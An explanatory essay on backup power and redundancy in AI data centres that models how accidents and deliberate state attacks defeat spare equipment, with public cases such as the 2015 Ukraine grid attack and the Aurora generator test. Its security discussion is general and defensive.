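# Attacks on backup power and the limits of redundancy in AI data centres

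## How do data centres keep running when the power fails?

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers running day and night and the electrical and cooling equipment they need. Banks, hospitals and governments depend on data centres, as do AI companies, which use them for training (building a model by long computation) and inference (running the finished model for users). A server stops as soon as it loses electricity, so operators build in redundancy, which means installing more equipment than the load requires to keep the service running when some of it fails. Much of that equipment is backup power, meaning the batteries, generators, fuel and switches that take over when the normal supply fails. Engineers developed this arrangement to handle accidents such as storms, worn parts and staff mistakes. It is harder to say whether it would also withstand a state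 that tries to disable the backups along with the primary supply, and the answer depends on details of how the equipment works.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at thousands of volts and has to be lowered to about one volt for the processors. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings during AI training, describes a power path that begins at a 13.8-kilovolt connection to the utility. A substation on the site lowers the voltage and feeds the switchgear, the breakers and switches that route current and cut off faulty sections. In the typical case that *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes, another transformer then lowers the voltage to 480 volts.

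The next stage is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which has a converter that turns alternating current into direct current, a battery, and a second converter that turns the current back again. Distribution units then carry power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) maps this hardware and shows the voltage falling further inside the rack, to about 48 volts, then 12, then roughly one at the chip.

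Power distribution in a data centre branches like a tree, so a fault nearer the grid affects more computers. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes main switchboards that feed smaller switchboards, which feed panels, which feed racks. The cluster's planners historically allowed 2.5 megawatts (MW) of computing per main switchboard, so 100 MW of computers would need forty.

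### The first minute without the grid

Most grid faults are very brief. In July 2024, a failed lightning arrester on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Nearby data centres dropped about 1,500 MW of demand, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The data centres' own protective controls had moved the load to backup power; no utility equipment had disconnected them.

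An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the data centre to battery within milliseconds. Manufacturers set it to switch at the slightest voltage sag because, as Power Magazine explains, switching needlessly is harmless compared with letting a rack lose power. When the grid voltage recovers, an ordinary battery UPS returns the load to the grid. Some sites also have controls that count disturbances and, after several in quick succession, keep the load on backup until someone switches it back manually. NERC attributed most of the lost load in 2024 to the interaction between these controls and the power line's automatic attempts to reconnect. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

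If the voltage does not come back, an automatic transfer switch detects the loss and signals the generators to start, according to the generator maker Kohler's *How A UPS and Backup Generator Work Together To Maintain Uptime*. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an unsigned comparison that is a weak source but adequate for rough timings, reports that a well-maintained diesel generator reaches full voltage in 8 to 12 seconds and takes over the load in under 15. Gas-fuelled piston engines need 15 to 30 seconds to start. Most UPS batteries last 5 to 15 minutes, which leaves time for a second attempt if a generator fails to start. Other sites replace the battery with a heavy flywheel, whose momentum carries the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

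The batteries can supply power only for a limited time. Song and colleagues list an incident in Dallas in which equipment at a data centre lost power because the UPS batteries ran down before anyone restored the supply.

Once the generators are running, a data centre needs enough fuel to keep them going, and enough water if its cooling system consumes it. Sites usually aim to hold at least 12 hours of both, according to Simonovich and Beato in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*. After that they depend on deliveries, and extra generators do not help if the fuel runs out. During the Spanish blackout of 2025, the aircraft maker Airbus ran critically short of diesel at its Madrid data centre because suppliers could not keep up with demand, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*.

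The whole sequence worked in March 2025, when a fire at the North Hyde substation in west London cut the supply to three large data centres and they kept running on their own generators. The local network company asked them to stay disconnected, or to draw no more than 1 MW, until it had a transformer back in service, and they kept generating until the grid could meet their full demand. Heathrow Airport lost one of its three supply points and closed. It had spare supply but could not bring it in quickly. The *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that the airport had planned on 10 to 12 hours to reconfigure its internal network.

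### Counting the spares

Engineers write N for the number of units that exactly carries the load. N+1 is one unit more than that, and 2N is two complete sets. Take a data hall that needs 10 MW and generators that supply 2.5 MW each:

| Arrangement | Generators | Total capacity | Left after one failure | Left after four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 4 | 10 MW | 7.5 MW | 0 |
| N+1 | 5 | 12.5 MW | 10 MW | 2.5 MW |
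| 2N | 8, in two sets of 4 | 20 MW | 17.5 MW | 10 MW |

With N, a single failure leaves a quarter of the hall without power. N+1 survives one failure but not two, and it has no spare while a unit is out for maintenance. With 2N, the operator can lose an entire set of equipment without losing power. 2N costs nearly twice as much as N, and designers often combine it with N+1. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun, 2026) describes a common pattern for very large sites, with N+1 for the grid transformers and generators and 2N for the UPS and the distribution paths behind it.

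The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centres and surveys their operators, has the best-known system for grading such designs, with four tiers. A Tier I site has a UPS, a generator and dedicated cooling but must shut down for maintenance. Tier II adds spare components, but a fault in the distribution path still stops the site. At Tier III, staff can take any component or path out of service for planned work without interrupting the computers. Tier IV is fault tolerant, meaning that the computers also keep running if a single piece of equipment fails or one path breaks.

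People often confuse Tier III with Tier IV. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* states that a Tier III site remains exposed to equipment failure and operator error. Staff can move the load before a planned removal, but a fault gives no warning, so surviving one requires equipment that isolates the damage automatically. Most data centres are nevertheless built to Tier III, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Understanding data center tier classifications*. An Uptime executive explains in that article that Tier III spares staff the danger of working on live electrical equipment. Even Tier IV, which is described as "fault tolerant", only promises protection against an individual failure.

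Sales material often gives each tier an availability percentage, the share of time a service is up. "Three nines" (99.9%) allows 8.8 hours of downtime a year, and "four nines" (99.99%) allows 53 minutes. The Uptime Institute (2021) removed these predictions from its standard in 2009, reasoning that how staff run a site can matter more than how well it is designed. It also estimates that builders carry out more than 85% of designs incorrectly, though that figure deserves some caution because Uptime sells the inspections that catch such errors.

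A deeper problem with nines is that they are averages. A site that goes down for 8.8 hours every year has three nines, and so does one that has a single thirty-day outage in 82 years. The British transmission network reported a reliability of 99.99993% for 2023/24, equivalent to about 22 seconds of outage a year, but customers supplied from North Hyde still lost power in March 2025.

### Spreading the work across buildings

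Operators can apply the same idea to whole buildings. Cloud companies divide their service into regions, each typically serving one part of a country, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres separated from the region's other zones so that the zones should not fail together. Customers run copies of an application in several zones, and software called a load balancer sends requests to whichever copies are working.

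The same arithmetic applies when the units are buildings. Three zones with 15 MW of computing each, sharing 30 MW of work, are N+1 because if any one loses power, the other two have just enough capacity to carry the load. If the operator has filled all three to capacity, the zones are still separate, but the remaining two can't take on the work of one that fails.

Data must also be copied. Between nearby zones, a system can wait for the second copy to be written before it confirms a transaction, so a failure loses no data. Between distant regions, that wait is too long for many uses, so the remote copy usually runs slightly behind. The drawbacks Lawrence lists for this approach include the cost of fast long-distance links and the difficulty of finding every hidden point on which all the copies depend. One example of such a point is the late 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud service, which was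 unrelated to power and which spare buildings did not prevent. A defect in the system managing network addresses for one of Amazon's databases spread wrong records and brought down dependent services for hours.

The method suits AI less well. Lawrence calls it a "non-starter" for training with current model designs, because the processors must exchange results with very little delay. Inference is easier to divide in principle, but the machines are so expensive that few operators will want to keep a second set idle.

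### How often the design fails

Uptime's surveys are the closest thing to a regular record of outages. In its *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 47% of operators reported an outage with some impact in the past three years, down from 74% in 2020. Of those, 10% described their worst outage as serious or severe, which on Uptime's scale starts at some financial loss and compliance breaches. That is roughly one in twenty of all operators over three years. Operators answered for their whole organisation, and many run several sites, so the rate for a single building should be lower.

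Power was the main cause of the most recent such outage in 56% of cases. Only 85 respondents answered that question, and the share a year earlier was 45%, so the evidence supports only a rough estimate of about half. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) does not list grid failure as a cause, because Uptime expects a resilient site to have its own power. If the grid fails and the servers stop, Uptime attributes the outage to something on site. Operators could name up to three of the most common causes of power-related outages, and 39% named UPS failures, 34% transfer switches and 28% generators, so the weak part of the power supply is largely the backup equipment.

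Backup power still works far more often than it fails. On 22 July 2026, a routine fault on one Virginia line led data centres to quickly move about 3,800 MW to their own supplies, the largest such event that PJM, the regional grid operator, has recorded. PJM complained that they had left the grid too readily. Of the operators who had suffered an outage, 89% told Uptime that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented it. They were judging in hindsight, but their answers suggest that the duplicated design is sound against ordinary faults and that people and procedures account for many of the remaining failures.

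This record provides little evidence about dedicated AI training sites, most of which are new and some of which were built quickly with relatively little backup power. The power failures it covers are also accidents, as the survey's list of causes includes information security but not physical sabotage.

### Accident, opportunist, state

Duplicated equipment protects fairly well against both accidents and opportunists. Lightning or a worn bearing usually disables one piece of equipment and leaves the spare beside it unaffected. Opportunists, such as a thief who cuts a cable for the metal or a criminal gang that breaks into whichever company has left a password exposed, take what is within reach and generally move on if the effort grows. If they damage one supply without knowing about the other, the service keeps running.

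A well-resourced attacker is a state, or a group with state support, able to study a site for months and strike several points at once. Such an attacker can look for a common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent units. An accident would cause such a failure only by chance.

Redundancy is defeated, as the term is used here, when service stops despite the spare equipment. If breakers have opened but the equipment is intact, staff can restore power within hours. If transformers or generators have burned, the site must wait for replacements, possibly for months. Even a short outage interrupts inference, and users lose the service at once unless another site takes over. Short outages disrupt training less. AI sites already stop and restart training runs whenever components fail, resuming from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run. A power cut of a few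 hours therefore delays the run by those hours plus the time needed to redo the work since the last save. If the site is offline for months, the operator can use the checkpoint only if it has enough computers elsewhere to load it on.

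## Why do spare power systems protect less against attackers than against accidents?

A spare generator is useful because generators seldom fail at the same time. If each of two generators fails to run one time in 50 when needed, and the failures are independent, both will fail only one time in 2,500. Most of the protection from redundancy depends on that independence. An attacker can remove it, because someone who has worked out how to disable one generator may already know how to disable the next. How much protection remains depends on quantities that no one seems to have published for data centres, but simple arithmetic shows which ones matter.

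### Independent failures

Suppose again that a data hall needs 10 MW and has 2.5 MW generators. Each generator has a 0.02 probability of failing to run during a grid outage, and the failures are independent. With four generators (N), all four must run. The probability of that is 0.98⁴, or 0.922, so the hall falls short of power in 7.8% of outages.

With five generators (N+1), the hall has enough power if at least four run. The probability that all five run is 0.98⁵, or 0.904. The probability that exactly one fails is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 0.092, since any of the five could fail. The two add up to 0.9962, so the hall falls short of power in 0.38% of outages, one-twentieth of the risk with four generators.

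But one spare can't protect an unlimited number of machines. Facilitiesnet's *N+1 Redundancy*, a trade article on UPS design, warns that a system of eleven small modules, ten of which must work, may be less reliable than a system with no spare. If every unit, small or full-size, has a 2% chance of failing, the eleven modules fall short 1.95% of the time, almost as often as a single full-size unit. The modules also feed a common switchboard, whose failures add to the risk. Designers traditionally use no more than five or six modules.

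### When failures share a cause

It is often wrong to assume that pieces of equipment in one building will fail independently. Five generators of the same model, with the same technician and fuel supplier, can all fail for one reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with developing the methods for estimating this risk, beginning with an American reactor safety study in 1975.

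The simplest method is the beta-factor model. Engineers divide a unit's failures into a share β, from causes common to the whole group, and a remainder that affects units one at a time. They then assume that a common cause disables every unit at once, as PTC's software manual *Beta Factor Model* explains.

Consider two units, either of which can carry the load. The pair fails if both units develop separate faults or if the common cause occurs. A separate fault has probability (1−β)p, so two of them coincide with probability (1−β)²p². The common cause has probability βp. The pair's failure probability is therefore about

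(1−β)²p² + βp.

With p = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the probability that both fail is 0.00036 + 0.00100, or 0.14%. If failures were independent, it would be 0.04%. A shared cause behind one failure in twenty therefore more than triples the risk of losing both, and accounts for nearly three quarters of that risk.

The effect is stronger in larger groups. The table applies the same two values to the 10 MW hall, assuming that any four working generators can supply it.

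| Generators installed | Shortfall if failures are independent | Shortfall if 5% of failures are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.38% | 0.45% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.11% |
| 8 | 0.000017% | 0.10% |

If failures are independent, eight generators fall short about once in six million outages. With common causes the risk never drops below βp, here 0.1%, or once in a thousand. After the sixth generator, more of the same machine is close to worthless. (With only four generators the common cause slightly lowers the risk, because failures that coincide spoil fewer outages than failures that come separately.)

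A failure at Sweden's Forsmark 1 nuclear reactor shows how a common cause can disable several backups at once. The reactor had four trains, or parallel sets, of emergency power equipment. Each had its own UPS, battery and diesel generator, and could supply half of what the reactor needed in an emergency. On 25 July 2006, a short circuit in the plant's switchyard sent a series of abnormally high and low voltages through the station, and two of the four UPS units failed.

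Those units also powered the instruments that measured the speed of two of the diesels. According to Nuclear Engineering International, both diesels then failed to start automatically, and half of the plant's internal 500-volt network had no power for about 22 minutes, until staff restored it by hand. During that time, the control room lost many of its readings. The two remaining trains were just enough to keep the core cool. The event was rated level 1 on the international scale of nuclear events, raised to level 2 because of the common-cause failure, according to the event report published by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear archive.

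*The Forsmark incident 25th July 2006*, by KSU, the Swedish nuclear industry's training company, lists two causes that any data-centre operator would recognise: the disturbance was more severe than the designers of the electrical systems had allowed for, and staff had replaced components in 2005 without testing them adequately afterwards. It is less clear why two UPS units failed and two did not. *Statement of opinion of the final report by AEG Power supply systems* (2006), a review by KTH, Stockholm's technical university, found that the supplier's investigation had not fully explained this.

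The beta-factor model cannot represent the failure of only two of Forsmark's four units, because it assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. The alpha-factor model, one of several more detailed methods, gives separate probabilities to events that disable two, three or four units. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists both models in a handbook for risk analysts. The number of failures mattered at Forsmark because a third would have left the reactor with half of the emergency power it needed.

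Operators shut down three other Swedish reactors with similar systems as a precaution, World Nuclear News' *Forsmark under scrutiny* reported. The regulator's conditions for restarting, which the power exchange Nord Pool (2006) passed on to its members, addressed the shared weakness. The plant had to make its battery-backed network withstand voltage surges, secure the electrical supply from the diesel generators, and ensure that similar errors could no longer disable several safety systems.

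### From chance to choice

The accidental short circuit at Forsmark exposed a weakness that several trains shared. An attacker looking for such a weakness would not have had to wait for an accident. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) argue in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that reliability analysis is misleading here. Analysts call a system robust if no single failure stops it and the combinations that would stop it are improbable, but an attacker can choose one of those combinations and cause it. Losing any of the ten possible pairs of generators would leave the five-generator hall short of power. The 0.38% is the chance that accidents will disable at least one pair, so it does not apply to an attacker who has already chosen which pair to disable.

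A different formula is needed for attacks. Let q be the probability that an attempt on one unit succeeds. Let c be the probability that the attacker's method works equally on all of the units, so that if it succeeds against one it succeeds against all. Otherwise, each unit requires a separate attempt with its own chance q. The probability of disabling n units is then

cq + (1−c)qⁿ.

Here n is the number of units the attacker has to disable. For an N+1 design, n is only two, however many generators the site has. The next table uses an invented value of 0.3 for q.

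| Units to disable | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |

If defeating one backup unit doesn't help an attacker defeat the others, each additional unit multiplies the difficulty of the attack. But if the same method of attack very probably works on every unit, adding three more lowers the risk by only about three percentage points. Adding units can't reduce the risk below cq, which is similar to βp in the earlier model.

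Engineers estimate β from past breakdowns, so it stays roughly the same whatever anyone intends, but the attacker partly chooses c. Suppose that an attacker has two methods (the numbers are again invented). The first has a 50% chance of working against any one unit, and its c is 10%. The second has a 30% chance against any one unit, and its c is 90%. Against a single unit, the attacker does better with the first method. Against two, the methods are about equal, at 27.5% and 27.9%. Against three, the first method succeeds 16% of the time and the second 27%, so the attacker switches to the second. A defender who had prepared for the first method would believe that the third unit had cut the risk to 16%, when it was still 27%.

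*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) contains a similar warning for networks in which an intruder has to get past several controls. It finds that defenders can do very badly if they assume the attacker follows a simple rule, because a real attacker can change course along the way.

The formula leaves out time, which can help either side. A failed attempt on one generator may alert the staff, who then guard the others, so later attempts would have a lower chance of success than q. That gives an attacker a reason to strike all the generators at once. An attacker can also wait until one generator is out for maintenance, when an N+1 site has no spare and n falls from two to one. Levitin and Hausken's *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts* studies systems that face both accidents and attacks,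 with a defender who divides a budget between spare units and protection.

The attacker's effort matters as well as probability. A state may put far more effort into studying the equipment and rehearsing than into the attack itself. Suppose preparing for one design takes 100 working days and attacking each unit takes 5. Disabling four identical units then takes 100 + 4 × 5 = 120 days, while disabling four units of different designs takes 4 × 105 = 420. The defender has to buy a whole generator to add a fifth unit, but this adds only 5 days to the attacker's work if the unit is identical to the others, compared with 105 if it has a different design.

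This reasoning applies only to attacks that depend on the design. An explosive drone, such as those that struck data centres in the Gulf, damages one manufacturer's generator as readily as another's. Against that kind of attack, distance between the units multiplies the attacker's work.

### Another spare or better protection?

A site that buys a fifth generator has less money for walls, guards or safer controls around the first four. Since the early 2000s, researchers have modelled this choice as a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker responds. In *Protection of simple series and parallel systems with components of different values*, Bier, Nagaraj and Abhichandani (2005) found that the best way to divide the money depends on how the parts are connected, how cost-effective each measure is, and the attacker's goals and resources.

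*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2005) reports a counterintuitive result about which parts of a system to strengthen first. If losing any one part stops the system, the defender should usually start with the most fragile part, but if the attacker has to disable every unit, it is better to start with the sturdiest.

In an example with invented numbers, two generators back each other up, and attacking either one costs the attacker 10. The sturdy generator survives an attack with probability 0.8 and the fragile one with probability 0.2. A sensible attacker starts with the sturdy generator, because if that attack fails, the power stays on and there is no point in attacking the other. The expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 10, or 12. If the defender can add 5 to the cost of attacking one generator, choosing the fragile one raises the attacker's expected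 cost to 13, while choosing the sturdy one raises it to 17.

I would be careful about carrying this over to a power plant.

Azaiez and Bier assume that attacks on different units succeed or fail independently, which is false when the units share a weakness. They also exclude systems that need more than one but not all of their units, such as a hall that needs four of its five generators. The defender in their model tries only to make attacks expensive, which may deter a small group, but a state can often afford them.

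Brown and colleagues modelled whole networks in which the defender protects some parts, the attacker destroys others, and the operator then runs what is left as well as possible. They tested the method on a standard imaginary grid with 69 power lines, where the attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour in unmet demand.

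The best plan protected only two of the four lines in that worst attack and brought the cost down to $421,028 an hour. With the same budget, the defender could instead protect all four and spend the rest as well as possible. The attacker would then pick four other lines, and the cost would be $538,192 an hour, which is 28% higher.

Brown and colleagues concluded that defenders should protect groups of critical components instead of backing up the least reliable ones. In a study of part of the US oil reserve, they found that if a connected core was protected, an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components to cut output below half. One weakness of the models is the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows everything. The three-stage calculation was also too hard for full-size grids in 2006. Alderson, Brown and colleagues later developed a way to solve such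 problems and applied it to a transport network in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense* (2011).

Neither approach says much about how many spares to buy. Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, come closer. They treat each attack as a contest in which a unit's chance of destruction is

Tᵐ / (Tᵐ + tᵐ),

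where T is the attacker's effort against the unit, t is the defender's effort to protect it, and m measures how much a small advantage counts. If the attacker spends twice as much as the defender, the unit is lost with probability 2/3 when m is 1 and 4/5 when m is 2.

Suppose a site splits its power plant into several smaller units without adding spare capacity. The attacker and defender both spread their effort more thinly, so each unit is as vulnerable as the whole plant was. Even if the split is free, the expected damage stays the same unless splitting changes m in the defender's favour. Splitting helps much more if any one of the units could carry the whole load, because the attacker must then disable every unit. With equal resources and m = 1, splitting the plant into two such units is worthwhile as long as it uses less than about 59% of the defender's budget.

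N+1 lies between these cases, and the formula gives a less favourable result for it. With equal resources and m = 1, each of the hall's five generators has an even chance of surviving. The probability that at least four survive is 6/32, so the hall falls short 81% of the time. A single large generator with all of the protection would fail 50% of the time. The extra targets outweigh the benefit of the spare once each unit's chance of loss exceeds about 13%, far above the 2% assumed for accidents.

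The comparison reverses if damage is measured by the amount of missing power. On average, the five generators leave the hall 3.8 MW short, and the single large one leaves it 5 MW short. Hausken and Levitin treat these two measures of damage separately, and which one suits a data centre depends on whether it can keep running with part of its load switched off. An inference service may be able to, but a training run that needs all of its processors has to stop, at least until staff restart it on fewer machines.

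*Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems* (Xiao and Peng, 2018) models a defender who can spend a fixed budget on spares, protection or decoys. As the attacker's resources grew, the best number of spares fell and the best number of decoys rose. As the attacker got better at recognising decoys, the best number of spares rose and the best number of decoys fell. A state has both money and good reconnaissance, which have opposite effects in the model, so the model gives no simple rule for defending against one. The safest reading of this work is that another spare is worth buying when each unit is already hard to disable and shares little with the others. Until then, the money is probably better spent on protection.

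### Does diversity restore independence?

If identical units share weaknesses, the natural solution is to buy different ones. The best-known test of that idea comes from software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities, working separately, write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and then ran every version on a million test cases.

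Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, far more than would be expected if they failed independently, so Knight and Leveson rejected that assumption. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same places.

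Power equipment can go wrong in the same way. Two manufacturers who build to the same specification may both overlook a disturbance that it omits. At Forsmark, the disturbance was worse than the designers had provided for. Different brands may also contain the same purchased parts or software. Buying from different manufacturers therefore doesn't necessarily change c very much.

Diversity would still have helped in the experiment, because most of the cases that defeated one program defeated only that one, and a second version would usually have given the right answer. The experiment also involved students, a single problem and randomly generated inputs. An attacker would instead look for inputs that defeat several programs at once, so the result is too optimistic for security. But finding those inputs means studying several designs, which is the extra preparation in the cost example above.

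Littlewood and Strigini (2004), who study software reliability, observe that people accept the value of fault tolerance less readily for deliberate faults than for accidental ones. They attribute part of the disagreement to reliability and security specialists having worked separately, and they warn against sweeping statements about redundancy or diversity. That warning seems right. How much a second design helps depends on how many of the attacker's methods would work on both designs, and someone has to examine the equipment to find out.

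Diversity also costs money. Two makes of generator require two stocks of parts and staff who know both, and staff are more likely to make mistakes on unfamiliar equipment. For this reason, Soikkeli, Casale and colleagues included affordability when they compared redundant servers with and without diversity during cyber attacks.

### When a spare adds a way in

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that a spare can be worse than a waste of money. He was writing about nuclear facilities, where the attacks of 11 September 2001 had led to calls for more guards, and gave three reasons why adding guards might reduce security.

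Redundancy can weaken security in three ways. First, every new guard is another person who might help an attacker, and one insider may be enough. Second, people relax when they believe someone else is watching. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer because of its backups may take risks it would otherwise have avoided.

The insider argument also applies to equipment in a limited way. Each additional generator or UPS brings technicians, suppliers and perhaps a network connection. If each unit gives an attacker an independent 2% chance of reaching a controller that all the units share, the risk is 2% with one unit and 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵) with five. The site needs only four of the five generators to supply enough power, but an attacker who gets in through any one of them can reach the shared controller.

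Adding a component to computer-controlled equipment can give an attacker either another route to the target or another obstacle. In *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security* (2021), the new component provides a parallel route to the same target. The defender's expected loss stays the same or rises, depending on how valuable the new component is. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on the Security of Interdependent Systems* (2023) also covers components that an attacker has to compromise in addition to the existing ones. The attack then needs one more step, and the expected loss can fall considerably. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding, going from three steps to four halves the attacker's overall chance of success, from 12.5% to 6.25%.

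Sagan's other two reasons concern how people respond to having a spare. A technician might test each generator less carefully because there is another, and a manager might postpone a repair for the same reason. Sagan supported the argument with reasoning and historical cases. He did not claim that redundancy always backfires or estimate how often the harm exceeds the benefit. For a data centre, the argument is strongest where new units join a shared control system or require more people to have access. It is weakest where a spare has its own controls, its own fuel and a small, well-vetted staff.

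## Have hackers attacked backup power?

In December 2015, attackers who had broken into three Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They had also scheduled UPS units inside the companies to switch off, so some equipment that staff needed for the repair lost power too. This is the best-documented case of hackers deliberately disabling backup power along with the main supply. The other public evidence is less direct and consists of a laboratory test, security flaws in UPS equipment, intruders in power companies' networks, and a small British generator that stopped for four days in 2026.

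### Ukraine, December 2015

The attackers had months to prepare. They probably got in through phishing emails that tricked recipients into opening a harmful file. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the earliest emails to May 2014, nineteen months before the blackout. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a study for the North American electricity industry, estimates that the attackers had access for more than six months. They collected passwords and learned how each company ran its network.

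On the afternoon of 23 December, the attackers struck all three companies within about half an hour, using the companies' own control systems to open breakers at substations. At two of the companies, operators watched the cursor move across their screens and could not stop it. E-ISAC counted at least 27 disconnected substations and suspected the true number was higher. Idaho National Laboratory puts the number above 50.

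To slow the repair, the attackers also erased computers, disabled the devices that linked control rooms to at least 16 substations, and flooded a call centre with automated calls. The UPS outages had the same purpose, according to an American government team that interviewed staff in Ukraine. The team published its findings in ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), and Power Magazine's *U.S. Cybersecurity Super Team Reveals How Attackers Prompted Ukraine Blackouts* (2016) quotes its assessment.

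The official and industry accounts differ on which systems lost their backup power:

| Account | Systems that the UPS units served |
|---|---|
| ICS-CERT, February 2016 | Servers |
| E-ISAC, March 2016 | Buildings or "data centers/closets" of at least one company |
| Idaho National Laboratory, June 2022 | One company's telephone exchange, and also control centres |

These descriptions may partly refer to the same equipment, since a telephone exchange can share a room with servers. The evidence is also incomplete. The American team relied on interviews and did not examine the technical evidence. It wrote only that the attackers "reportedly" scheduled the disconnections. E-ISAC thought the attackers had probably made sure their changes to the UPS were ready, but found too little forensic evidence to prove it.

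Losing the telephones made the repair harder to coordinate, because dispatchers' screens were unusable and they needed another way to learn which areas had lost power and to direct crews. Idaho National Laboratory concluded that the UPS outage and the flood of calls seriously weakened communication among responders. The UPS outages did not cause the blackout, and it is unclear how much they prolonged it.

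Staff took the control systems offline, drove to the substations and worked the breakers by hand. The attackers could not stop them from closing breakers on the spot, so power was back within about six hours. The attack did no catastrophic damage to the grid. It mainly destroyed hard drives and the small devices that carried commands to the substations. Because of those losses, the companies were still operating substations by hand more than two months later.

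The attack is also discouraging for diversity as a defence. The three companies used different systems to manage their networks, and all three lost control. According to E-ISAC, the attackers must have studied each system, and they also targeted things the companies had in common, such as Windows computers. In terms of the cost example from the previous section, diversity made the attackers prepare three times, but they had the resources to do so.

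The attackers used stolen passwords and the equipment's normal functions, and E-ISAC saw no sign that they had exploited a software flaw to get in. A UPS with no known flaws would still have switched off, because its owner is supposed to be able to schedule a shutdown.

Ukrainian officials quickly blamed Russia's security services, while E-ISAC and the American team left the question open. In October 2020 the US Department of Justice charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks, including those on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. No court has tested the accusation, but public attribution of cyberattacks is rarely firmer than charges against individual officers.

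### Damage through the controls

The heavy electrical equipment in Ukraine survived, but an earlier test in the United States had shown that harmful commands could wreck such equipment. In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory sent such commands to the controls of a 2.25 MW diesel generator, almost as large as the generators in the 10 MW example. The machine shook, smoked and stopped, too badly damaged to run. The public learned of the test, known as Aurora, when CNN broadcast a video of it that September.

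Aurora showed that commands alone can wreck a large machine. If this happened to a data centre's backup generator, an outage that would have lasted hours could last until the generator is replaced.

The engineers already had access to the controls, so the test did not show whether an outsider could do the same at a working site, or how hard it would be to get that access. They damaged one generator, not a whole group. That generator was connected to a grid, whereas standby generators mostly run while the site is cut off from the grid, so the result does not apply directly to them. Manufacturers have since sold hardware designed to prevent this kind of damage, and no publicly known attack has destroyed a generator in this way.

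### Flaws in UPS equipment

Many UPS units have a network connection, which lets staff check the batteries remotely and shut servers down safely before the batteries run out. Intruders can also target this connection. The UPS is an attractive target because the servers' power normally passes through it, so shutting off its output can stop them even while the grid and the generators are working.

In March 2022 the security company Armis disclosed three serious flaws in UPS units from one of the largest manufacturers. The manufacturer had sold more than 20 million units, but the flaws did not affect every model. The manufacturer released updates, and Armis knew of no attack that had used the flaws.

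Later that month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into UPS units connected to the internet, often because the owners had never changed the factory password. They advised owners to take the management connections off the internet. This warning is stronger evidence than the Armis findings because it concerned real intrusions, but it did not describe any resulting outage or give the number of units breached.

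The next prominent findings came from Claroty, which sells security products for industrial equipment. *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (June 2026) reported two critical flaws in the network cards of another manufacturer's UPS units. Claroty did not say how many devices had the flaws. The manufacturer worked with Claroty to fix the flaws before publication.

Many owners are slow to install fixes. Claroty's *State of CPS Security* covers 16,057 UPS units in some of the world's largest data centres, and 23% of them ran outdated firmware (the software built into a device). Only 86 units, about one in 190, were directly exposed to the internet, and 101 had a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited somewhere. But 86% of all the units used communication methods that Claroty classes as insecure, mostly an old industrial standard that does not check who is sending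 a command.

An attacker would usually have to go through another system to reach backup power. Claroty found that 18% of the infrastructure devices it studied, which included power and cooling equipment, were "one hop" from a system with risky connections to the internet. This gives attackers an opportunity, but they would still have to take over the system in between. Claroty also has a commercial interest in making the number sound alarming.

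Claroty makes a stronger point about redundancy, which is that backup hardware may have the same weaknesses as the equipment it backs up. If both sets of UPS equipment at a 2N site use the same network card and staff manage them over the same network, the same attack may work on both. In the previous section's terms, c is then close to 1, and the second set protects far less against an intruder than against worn parts.

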